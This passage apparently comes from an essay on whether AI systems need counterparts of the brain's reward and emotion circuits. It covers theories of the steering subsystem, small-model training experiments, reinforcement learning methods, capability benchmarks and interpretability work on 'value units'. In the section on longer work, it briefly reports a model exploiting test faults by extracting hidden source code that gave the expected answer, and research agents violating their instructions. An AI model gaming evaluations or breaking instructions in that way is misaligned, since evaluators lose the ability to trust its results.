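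The models also get help that a child doesn't, because their developers usually train them on the same text several times, up to ten times in the recent competitions. The organisers once defended this by saying that people can return to their memories. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence that children learn syntax this way.

So the gap is real, but its size ranges from small for everyday grammar to large for unusual sentences. These tests don't cover most of what a thirteen-year-old can do.

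### How an inborn reward could attach to a learned idea

Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem offers one explanation of why people learn from so little data. Its best-known advocate is Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research. His essay in Asterisk begins by asking how evolutionarily old brain circuits can react to concepts a person has learned. His example is the shame he feels after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The feeling presumably depends on old circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but those circuits contain no concept of a scientist, or even of respect. He learned such concepts after birth, and his genes couldn't have specified which neurons in his cortex would represent them.

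Byrnes's answer begins with crude inborn detectors in the steering subsystem, which processes some sensory input itself. For example, the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, picks out movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Suppose a small girl grabs her brother's toy and her father looms over her with an angry face. Without any prior learning, her detectors respond, she shrinks back, and the steering subsystem issues a negative reward.

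At the same time, a circuit that Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor is learning to predict that reaction. It receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem, including some that represent her father's disapproval and others that represent the rain outside. Connections from neurons that help predict the shrinking back survive and the rest weaken, so the assessor soon responds to her father's disapproval but not to the rain. This is learning from prediction errors again, but the assessor predicts a particular bodily reaction instead of the total reward to come.

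The assessor's inputs are concepts, so it can make the same prediction in situations with no angry face. As the girl grows up, her cortex comes to represent something like "a person whose opinion of me counts", and the same neurons may respond to her father, a teacher and, eventually, a respected colleague. Merely thinking that the colleague has noticed her mistake then activates the assessor, which triggers the old reaction. The steering subsystem still has no concept of a colleague. It receives only a signal that shame is appropriate, and it responds with a negative reward, which teaches her to check her facts next time.

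Laughter could develop in the same way. Byrnes thinks that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal detects slight danger but is basically safe, as in tickling or a play fight. Marblestone writes that researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. A baby laughs at peekaboo, and an assessor that learns to predict these moments could later respond to an awkward silence or a joke, where the danger is social and the person must judge whether they are safe.

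Byrnes suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of assessors. One predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, much like a value function. Others predict whether the person is about to cry, get goosebumps or flee. Their location is uncertain. Byrnes puts most of them in the striatum and nearby regions, but Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone*, that parts of the amygdala and cortex might do this.

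So far, this theory explains how people come to care about things, but not why they need so little data. Inborn signals might direct a child to the most useful part of her experience. If she finds faces and voices rewarding, she will spend her days on what she needs to learn language. The signals might also help her learn more from each event. With hundreds of assessors, she can correct hundreds of predictions about the same afternoon, whereas one score at the end of the day would give her only one number to learn from.

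Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman published a computational model in 2012 that shows how a simple inborn cue could start a chain of learning. The model detects events in which one thing makes another move, and labels the mover as a hand. Once it can recognise hands, it uses them to learn which way a face is looking, on the assumption that people look at what their hands are doing. A child who can follow someone's gaze can then find out what an unfamiliar word refers to. The model learns without anyone labelling pictures for it. It shows that such a chain is possible, but not that infants use it.

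### Marblestone's case for training signals

Marblestone divides any learning system into its architecture, its learning rule and its training signals. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered the first two and neglected the third. They tend to train a network on one mathematically simple goal, such as predicting the next word. He suspects that evolution built into the brain many specific goals, for different regions and stages of childhood, that together work like a curriculum.

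One of his arguments is that the genome is too small to hold the connection strengths of a trained network the size of the cortex. Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes (its three billion letters would need only about a quarter of that if stored compactly), and only a fraction of it concerns the brain. An inborn reward, however, might take no more information than a line of computer code, so a thousand of them would easily fit. This is a good argument against the idea that people are born with detailed knowledge, but it doesn't favour rewards over architecture or learning rules, because a better learning rule would also fit into a few lines.

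He finds more direct support in songbirds. A young bird listens to an older tutor, memorises the song and then practises thousands of times. While it practises alone, dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the remembered song or further from it. When it performs for a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. So the brain can produce a reward by comparing the animal's own behaviour with something it has learned, without food or any other external reward. This is an important part of Byrnes's theory. But a bird that needs thousands of attempts is a good example of learning from little data only if one counts the tutor's songs and ignores the practice.

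Fruit flies provide evidence that a brain can have many teaching signals at once. A fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, and each kind signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. This resembles a small set of Thought Assessors. It also suggests that having many teaching signals is very old and common. If so, the number of signals can't by itself explain why people learn more than other animals, and the human signals would have to be better for them to explain it.

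Researchers have traced circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. Marblestone also cites mouse-brain atlases by Chen, Macosko and others, in which the steering regions have far more cell types than the cortex. Some of those cells may produce teaching signals, but many presumably control breathing, swallowing and other behaviour that involves no teaching.

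There is therefore direct evidence from animals for separate teaching signals, for rewards based on learned memories and for inborn social drives. The Thought Assessors for human shame or friendship are still conjecture, and none of these studies measured whether the signals reduce how much experience an animal needs to learn. Marblestone calls his general view a "hunch" and Byrnes's theory "very speculative", and in his essay he describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". He also told Patel that it is hard to say what the next experiment should be, and he thinks proper tests may have to wait for large brain-mapping projects.

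### Sutskever's more limited claim

Ilya Sutskever and Marblestone both connect emotion with efficient learning, but their positions differ. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever told Patel that a case like Elliot's might mean that evolution hardcoded emotions to modulate the human value function in some important way. He didn't claim that a machine would need the same thing built in. When Patel asked whether a model might pick it up from pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text, Sutskever replied that it could, but that this wasn't obvious.

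A value function would help a model with mathematics much as it helps the rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze. In Sutskever's example, a model has spent a thousand steps on an approach that does not work. The value function signals the failure at that point, so the model can learn from it without waiting for a grade on its final answer. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he also said that anything one can do with a value function can be done without it, "just more slowly".

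With that qualification, Sutskever is saying that a value function is optional for what a machine could eventually do. But slower learning matters when the question is why people learn from so little data, and a value function might be part of the answer. A teenager learning to drive can tell at once that she has taken a corner badly, without waiting for the instructor's comment or a crash, and after about ten hours she can drive.

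Sutskever nevertheless thinks the deeper problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are an even more extreme version of the first student. With a better value function, the first student would notice sooner when a solution was failing, but it isn't clear that he would gain the second student's ability to apply what he knows to a new kind of problem.

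The two men also mean different things by reward, since Marblestone's thesis concerns the inborn reward function and Sutskever is talking about the learned value function. Byrnes's theory connects the two functions, because a Thought Assessor is a learned estimate of an inborn signal. If the theory is right, it also explains how evolution could give people desires as abstract as the wish for social standing, which Sutskever said he couldn't explain.

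### Experiments that change the training signal

If richer signals reduce the amount of data a learner needs, a small language model should learn faster when its developers add such signals. Mayer Martins and colleagues tested this by training copies of a small model, the students, on different amounts of text and then having each student write 331,200 stories from the same opening. A larger model, the teacher, gave each story up to three points for readability, coherence and creativity, and the students learned to earn higher scores. They also received a bonus for length.

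The student that read 90 million words before the lessons and 1 million during them wrote better stories than a student that read 500 million words without feedback. By this measure, the 1 million words with feedback helped at least as much as another 410 million words of ordinary prediction would have.

That ratio overstates the benefit of the feedback. The students read the same 90 million words of text repeatedly, so the extra 410 million words were repetitions. Each student also wrote about 20 million words during the lessons, which the comparison leaves out. The teacher that awarded the points also judged the result. It had learned from a vast amount of text, and some of what it had learned presumably reached the students through the scores. A child gets the same kind of help from her parents, but not from an inborn reward circuit, which has no such knowledge.

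Two other results limit the conclusion. A student trained on only 20 million words gained almost nothing from the lessons, apparently because its stories were too poor for the scores to guide it. The lessons also hardly changed the students' grammar, although their results on a standard test of keeping track of characters and objects rose slightly, from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. Feedback seems to have helped them use language they had already learned.

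Stöpler and colleagues tried a reward closer to a child's reason for talking, which is to be understood. One model, the speaker, summarised a passage. A second model, the listener, answered a question about the passage using only the summary. The speaker's reward was larger the closer the listener's answer came to the correct one. To stop the speaker from copying the passage, the researchers penalised either the summary's length or wording to which the listener assigned a low probability.

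In a preliminary test, ungrammatical summaries led to worse answers, so the reward contained some information about grammar. But the speaker's grammar didn't improve in any version of the experiment. When long summaries were penalized, the speaker dropped small words such as "the" and "of", and it became worse at judging which sentences were grammatical. Toddlers also leave these words out, but they later learn to use them. They might have some further signal, such as a wish to sound like everyone else, or they might learn in a different way.

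The BabyLM results also bear on Marblestone's idea of an inborn curriculum. Participants have tried presenting text in order of difficulty, for example from short sentences to long ones, without consistent gains. Methods that adjust training to the model's progress have had larger effects. One of them gives the model less practice on words it already predicts easily. This makes a fixed order of lessons look less promising than a drive such as curiosity, which responds to what the learner still doesn't know.

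The wording of what children hear doesn't seem to explain why they learn from so little data. GPT-2 models scored the same on the grammar test BLiMP whether researchers trained them on 4.3 million words from conversations with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. Among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, children learn to talk even though adults rarely speak directly to them when they are young. This is easier to explain if children find other people's speech interesting in itself than if they depend on constant feedback from caregivers.

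No model in these experiments had anything like Byrnes's steering subsystem. Researchers could test the idea directly by training two copies of a network on the same child-sized supply of video and speech, and giving one of them built-in detectors for faces, voices and gaze that supply extra training signals. They could then measure how much data each copy needed to reach the same level of skill. They would also need a third copy with the same number of arbitrary detectors, to check whether any benefit came from those particular signals or just from having extra ones.

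### Rival explanations

Evolution might have given people a head start through good assumptions instead of good rewards. Statisticians call the assumptions a learner brings to its data a prior. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, measured how much a prior can reduce the data a learner needs. They had a network practise on many small artificial languages, each defined by a short rule such as "one or more copies of AB". After each language, they adjusted the network's starting connections so it would learn the next one more easily. Then they tested it on 56 new languages.

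A standard network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program with the right assumptions built in. The network with the adjusted starting connections nearly matched the program. It had the same architecture as the standard network and learned each new language by the same procedure, so the difference came entirely from the prior in its starting connections, and no reward was involved. The artificial languages suited that prior because the researchers built both from the same kinds of rule. On 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, the advantage was narrower. The network did better than a standard one on particular features of English, such as phrases nested inside phrases.

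A preference for simple patterns would also fit easily into the genome. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people strong priors for sight and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. He doubts that it did so for mathematics or programming, which are too recent, and concludes that people probably just have a better way of learning. But people invented algebra and programming languages and presumably kept the versions that learners could grasp, so mathematics may suit the human mind partly because people shaped it.

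If people do have a better way of learning, engineers might find some of it without studying emotion. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. They used larger models, trained them on the same text repeatedly, made the penalty on large connection strengths about 30 times heavier than usual, and combined the predictions of several models. They estimate that this recipe matches their baseline with 5.17 times less data. That improvement is small compared with the gap of 10,000 times or more between models and people, but the models were still trained only to predict text, so it shows that standard training wastes data for reasons unrelated to reward.

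Word counts also leave out most of what a child takes in. She hears "cup" while she holds one and someone points at it, but a transcript records only the word. If her senses supply much of the information, she learns from far more data than 100 million words contain. This can't be the whole explanation, because children born blind also learn to talk, and Sutskever points out that a five-year-old has spent most of her life inside one house and can still recognise cars well enough to drive. Rich experience may also work together with inborn rewards, since a child benefits only if she is interested in the cup or in the person pointing at it.

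A person goes on learning in every job she takes, whereas the knowledge stored in a standard language model stays fixed once its training ends. Sutskever considers this continual learning important enough to imagine a future superintelligence as a gifted fifteen-year-old who knows little and learns each profession by practising it. But continual learning doesn't reduce the number of examples needed for each new thing, so it doesn't explain why people learn from so little data. A model that could update itself every day might still need thousands of examples where a person needs three.

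The last rival explanation is the architecture of the cortex, which Marblestone himself takes seriously. A language model learns to predict in one direction, from earlier words to the next. He suggests that any patch of cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, inferring a sight from a sound or a cause from its effect. This would let it learn more from each experience. Others propose that the visual system has built-in assumptions about objects, such as that they are bounded by surfaces and that nearer objects hide those behind them. Marblestone admits that researchers can't yet distinguish these explanations from his own, because they don't know what learning rule the cortex uses or exactly how its areas connect.

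The BabyLM scores give some support to the idea of flexible prediction. GPT-2 predicts only the next word, while ELC-BERT learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, and ELC-BERT scored higher after training on 10 million words than GPT-2 did after 100 million. The two models differ in other ways too, so the change of task may not explain the whole difference. If it explains most of it, then Marblestone is right that a network can learn from much less data when AI researchers change what they train it to do. But the change in this case was to hide different words, and it involved nothing like hunger, shame or a wish for company.

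## What can machines do without such circuits?

The small language models in these experiments learned mainly by predicting text, without any reward. Commercial models start the same way, but their developers then train them further with reinforcement learning. No chatbot has dopamine cells or an amygdala, so the abilities of the leading ones are good evidence of what machines can do without the brain's circuits. They are much weaker evidence of what machines can do without reward, because reward helped to shape them.

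### Where reward enters a language model

In pre-training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the text is "the monkey drank the juice" and the network gives "juice" a probability of 0.25, the error is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.69. The training procedure then adjusts the network's connections to make "juice" slightly more probable next time. This prediction error depends only on how probable the network considered the actual next token, not on whether the text describes something good or bad, so sentences about feasts and famines are treated the same way. The procedure also needs the correct token to calculate the adjustment, whereas a reward indicates only how well the learner did.

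In the later stage, the model writes complete answers and something outside the network scores them. For mathematics and programming, the scorer is usually a verifier, a program that compares the answer with a known one or runs the code. For open-ended requests, it is often a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

A score is useful only if the learner can tell whether it is better than expected. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains another network as a value function to supply the expectation. *OR Else* (2026) traces a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization, to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which introduced it for a mathematics model and later used it for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average score serves as the expectation. *Mechanistically Interpreting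 the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for each answer's "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right the first and last time, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the tokens in the first and last answers more probable and those in the other two less probable, within limits that keep the model from changing too much at once. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation with a slightly different formula, which gives ±0.87.)

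If only the first answer is right, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Like δ, the advantage compares a reward with an expectation. But a temporal-difference learner corrects its expectations at every step, while this method calculates a new one from each group of finished answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, notes that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If nine good steps lead up to one mistake, training discourages all ten. Sutskever expects a value function to reduce this kind of waste.

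Once trained, the model normally runs without a scorer or a separate value network. Reward helped train it but plays no direct part in its answers, much as a habit learned through reward later runs without it. The model may have developed value signals of its own, but nobody can tell from the training method whether it did.

### Learning from wins and losses

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, published in 2017 by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games by playing against itself, starting with random moves. For any board position, its network produced a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 estimating who would win. Before each move, the program searched through likely continuations and used the value to judge the positions it reached, without playing each one to the end. After each game,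 training adjusted the network to bring its value for every position closer to the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and its move probabilities closer to the moves that the search had favoured.

After three days and nearly five million games of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the best chess programs.

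These programs used a value function both to learn and to play. Their reward was a single number at the end of the game, and they had no hunger, no body and no separate signal for danger. People still supplied the rules and the definition of winning, and the programs could practise in a perfect simulation as often as needed.

### Where machines match or exceed people

In mathematics, leading models now solve problems that few people can attempt. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, that OpenAI model scored 38 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98 per cent for a later model, GPT-6 Astra. The two scores are for slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch published a corrected version in June with 43 problems instead of 48.

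OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems, so its models' scores should be treated with caution. But GPT-5.4 solved 55 per cent of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen and 25 per cent of the others. Epoch doesn't consider the difference statistically significant, and the result gives no sign that access helped.

In November, the commentator Zvi wrote in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in a form that software can check line by line. This is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because the result is extraordinary, the source is a newsletter, and a person shares the credit.

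ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing how well a machine learns from little data. A player gets an unfamiliar game with no instructions and has to discover by experiment what the moves do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for the model, depending on which software (the "harness") connects it to the game.

| Harness | What the model keeps as it plays | Best score |
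|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier hidden reasoning, with long sessions compressed | 99.9% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet, like many others, had compared the 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That earlier score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent.

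People can solve all the games, but GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. A machine can therefore learn a new game from less experience of that game than most people need, although it starts with far more experience of other things. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that the model has reached human-level general intelligence.

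Forecasting is less clear-cut, because nobody can look up the answer in advance. In summer 2025, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest to predict world events. It beat most of the human entrants but not the best. That result predates all the models discussed here, so it is only a lower limit on what machines can do now.

### Longer and messier work

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model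 a 50 per cent chance of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that a model's time horizon doesn't capture how much its success varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

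Horizons also shrink when the required reliability rises. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50 per cent success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, puts it at about four hours for 80 per cent success.

METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new suite of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task models can handle doubles every 3.6 months.

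The models did worse on the tasks in the new suite that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Cheating makes the horizons harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of doing the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

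Work inside AI companies is a harder test than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have results that a program can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's November update estimates how often the company's agents (models that act through software tools) finish without such help.

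| Research tasks at OpenAI | Completed alone, March 2026 | Completed alone, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

So an agent that might complete a week-long task on METR's suite about half the time succeeds about as often on a task of a few hours at OpenAI. Naam estimates that agents can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google 80 per cent of the time. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and he is arguing against forecasts of very rapid progress. But even if he were off by a factor of five, the gap between tests and everyday work would still be large.

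Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They took questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have found the answers in their training text, and asked the original researchers to review the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents' records showed that they sometimes violated their instructions. Two projects is a very small sample, and reviewers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly.

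The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's specialists credit the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra mostly to people. One of them believed he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he wasn't at all confident that this would last.

### Why success doesn't settle the question

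A model can solve research problems in mathematics without an amygdala, but it may still need some of the functions of reward circuits. Its developers trained it with rewards, and a verifier that marks answers right or wrong does part of what reward circuits do for an animal.

The model also learned from text written by people whose emotion circuits were working, including warnings about dishonest business partners, accounts of surgeons' worst mistakes, and arguments about whether to leave a secure job. A model could learn from these that Elliot should not have put his savings into that business, even though it has never had anything to lose. Human emotions also influence the model through reward models, which imitate the preferences of human raters.

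This objection fails for board games, because AlphaZero learned them without human examples. But AlphaZero doesn't show that it fails for research, law or friendship, where there is no perfect simulator and nobody can write down a rule for winning. AlphaZero also depended completely on reward, while a language model that has only been pre-trained uses no reward but depends completely on human text. Every system described here that shows broad ability relied on reward, human text or both.

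If the necessity claim requires every capable system to have its own counterpart of the emotion circuits, then a machine that got good judgement from books would be a counterexample, however much it owed to the people who wrote them. People also rely on borrowed knowledge, as Burke and Wills found when they had to live without what the Yandruwandha knew. The objection that machines borrow from people supports only a weaker claim, that emotion must have contributed at some point to the knowledge a system uses. Even that claim is difficult to apply to ARC-AGI-3, because the model could have learned general habits of exploration from human writing, but not the solution to a game it had never seen.

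### Other reasons to fail

The models' failures don't establish that machines need such circuits. Like Elliot, models do best when somebody else sets the problem and defines success, so they may lack what he lost. But many other faults can produce the same behaviour, and there is direct evidence for several of them.

Uneven training may be one reason models do better at some tasks than others. Epoch AI finds that recent progress has sped up mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and so can use reinforcement learning most easily. Models get much less of this training in choosing research topics, because the results may take years to appear and people disagree about them. Lack of practice could therefore explain poor performance without any lack of emotion, just as a person with healthy emotions would play chess badly after only a few games.

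Missing context is another factor. METR likens the professionals it timed to new recruits, while an employee at OpenAI can draw on months of conversations and past failures. Someone who assumes an agent knows all this may give it a vague request.

Memory can matter even more. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 points when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, which removed almost the whole deficit. Someone who saw only the lower score might have blamed a lack of curiosity or persistence.

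The pattern of failures at OpenAI doesn't fit a missing emotion particularly well either. Agents succeeded alone in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds a figure of 69 per cent for communication. If the main problem were a lack of feeling for what matters, one would expect communication to be harder than code. The overall success rate also doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks, and OpenAI doesn't mention any attempt to add emotions. (Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the models themselves may have improved by more or less than that.)

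The lack of something like a value signal could still explain part of the gap, especially when an agent persists with an approach that has stopped working. To test this, researchers would have to add a running estimate of progress to an agent without changing its memory, tools or the rest of its training. If the agent then dropped bad plans sooner, that would support the need for a value function, but it would not show that the agent needed fear or disappointment.

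### Is reward enough?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that reward could produce every part of intelligence. They hypothesise that intelligence and its various abilities serve to maximise reward for an agent acting in its environment. In their example, a squirrel seeking as much food as possible has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, allow for the seasons and deal with rivals. In a rich enough world, they argue, a simple goal requires many abilities, and an agent that learns well enough by trial and error could acquire them all.

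If this claim is right, reward is sufficient for general intelligence, but something else might also produce it. The claim also gives little support to the idea that a machine needs many drives like those of an animal, because one simple reward is supposed to be enough.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton applied the idea to current AI. They expect models that learn from human text to run short of useful new material, and propose agents that learn from long streams of their own experience. The rewards would come from measurable effects in the world. For example, a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity. The user's feedback would determine how much each one counts.

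Peter Vamplew and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* against reducing an agent's needs to a single number. If a designer adds the needs together in advance, the agent learns one fixed compromise between them. An agent that keeps them separate can adjust when its priorities change, without relearning everything. Defenders of a single reward can reply that the total could depend on the agent's current state, so that food counts for more when the agent is hungry. That works in principle, but it moves much of the difficulty into designing the reward.

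David Abel and colleagues, including Precup and Singh, also proved mathematically in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no reward depending only on the present situation and action can express certain tasks. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms and must press the same colour of button in both, either red or blue. For both correct patterns to be best, all-red and all-blue must earn the same total. The two mixed patterns contain the same four button presses as the two correct ones, so each pair earns the same combined total. At least one mixed pattern must therefore earn at least as much as a correct one. The designer can solve this by letting the robot remember the last colour it pressed, so the result limits simple rewards more than it refutes the general hypothesis.

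Byrnes raised a different problem in a 2021 reply, *Reward Is Not Enough*. If reward trains an agent's beliefs as well as its actions, the agent may learn to avoid unwelcome truths. A person who feels bad whenever she thinks about a lump on her neck might learn not to think about it. Byrnes concludes that the part of a system that predicts the world needs to learn from the accuracy of its predictions, separately from reward. The training of current language models has some of this separation, since they learn to predict text before they are trained with reward.

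That first stage also avoids a practical problem. An agent can learn from reward only if it sometimes earns one, and a network that began with random connections would almost never write a correct proof. All four of its answers would almost always score zero. AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because one side wins every game of Go, however badly both play. Outside games, the most capable systems so far have combined reward with a lot of human knowledge, so they don't test whether reward would have been enough without it.

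## Have language models developed counterparts of reward and emotion circuits?

Developers don't build a value function or an emotion circuit into a finished chatbot, but one could form during training, because training strengthens any internal signal that helps the network predict text or earn reward. To find out whether this has happened, researchers have to examine the network's activity while it runs.

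Researchers can measure and alter activity inside a language model far more precisely than in a brain. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers can read each one, set it to zero or add to it, and rerun the model on the same question.

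### Units that track success

In 2024, researchers gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, three simple tasks in which it had to learn from rewards listed in its prompt. Its connections stayed fixed, so it could learn only through its hidden states. Some patterns in those states closely matched the temporal-difference error, the signal often attributed to dopamine cells. Interfering with these patterns changed the model's estimates of value. The model had been trained only to predict text, so such a signal can form without training on reward.

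Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals in models solving mathematics problems. They trained a probe, a small separate network that takes the model's hidden state as input, to estimate the chance that the model's answer would be correct. Each finished answer scored 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the probe learned from these scores token by token, using the temporal-difference method.

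The researchers then ranked the numbers in the hidden state by how heavily the probe relied on them and discarded the lowest-ranked. In several models, the top 1 per cent (about 36 numbers in Qwen-2.5-7B) predicted success about as well as the full list. Xu and colleagues call these numbers "value neurons", but each is a position in the hidden state, so "value units" is less misleading.

These predictions were only moderately accurate before the model started to answer. Averaged across four models and two sets of questions, the value units ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong 67 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent, and question length alone gave 62 per cent. For the smallest model, question length was a better predictor than the value units. At the start, the units may therefore mostly reflect how hard a question looks. By the end of an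 answer, their score was mostly above 80 per cent.

To look for prediction errors, Xu and colleagues divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. If 3 of 10 completions are correct when started before a paragraph and 8 of 10 are correct when started after it, that paragraph has an error of +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict these errors and called the units it relied on most "dopamine neurons". In the published examples, the activity of one such unit peaked when the model found the key step in a problem and dipped when the model made a logical mistake.

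Those examples are clearer than the overall results. Averaged over all layers of one Qwen model, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual errors was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. That figure includes only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. With the cut-off at 10 points, the correlation was 0.15.

The signal is weak but can still help models solve problems. The researchers had three models write four versions of each next step and used the probe from the best layer to choose among them. The models solved 72.3 per cent of problems on average, compared with 66.1 per cent when the choice was random and 67.3 per cent when the model itself estimated which version was correct. This shows that the information is present in the hidden state and that an outside program can use it, but not whether the model uses it in the same way.

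The name "dopamine" also suggests more than the experiment can show. Dopamine helps an animal learn for next time, but a model's connections don't change while it writes an answer, so its error signal could at most influence what it writes next.

### Switching the units off

To test whether the model needs its value units, Xu and colleagues set 1 per cent of the units in one layer to zero. They used a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning and gave it MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The intact model solved 75.2 per cent of them.

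| Layer | Value units off | Random units off | Units with large weights and activity off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Switching off the value units severely impaired the model, while switching off random units had little effect. The researchers also trained a probe to predict the next token instead of success, and switching off the units it relied on most did no harm.

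They then checked whether the damage was specific to reasoning. With the value units in layer 2 off, accuracy fell from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on school mathematics problems and from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent on science questions. Accuracy hardly changed on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one and falling from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on the other.

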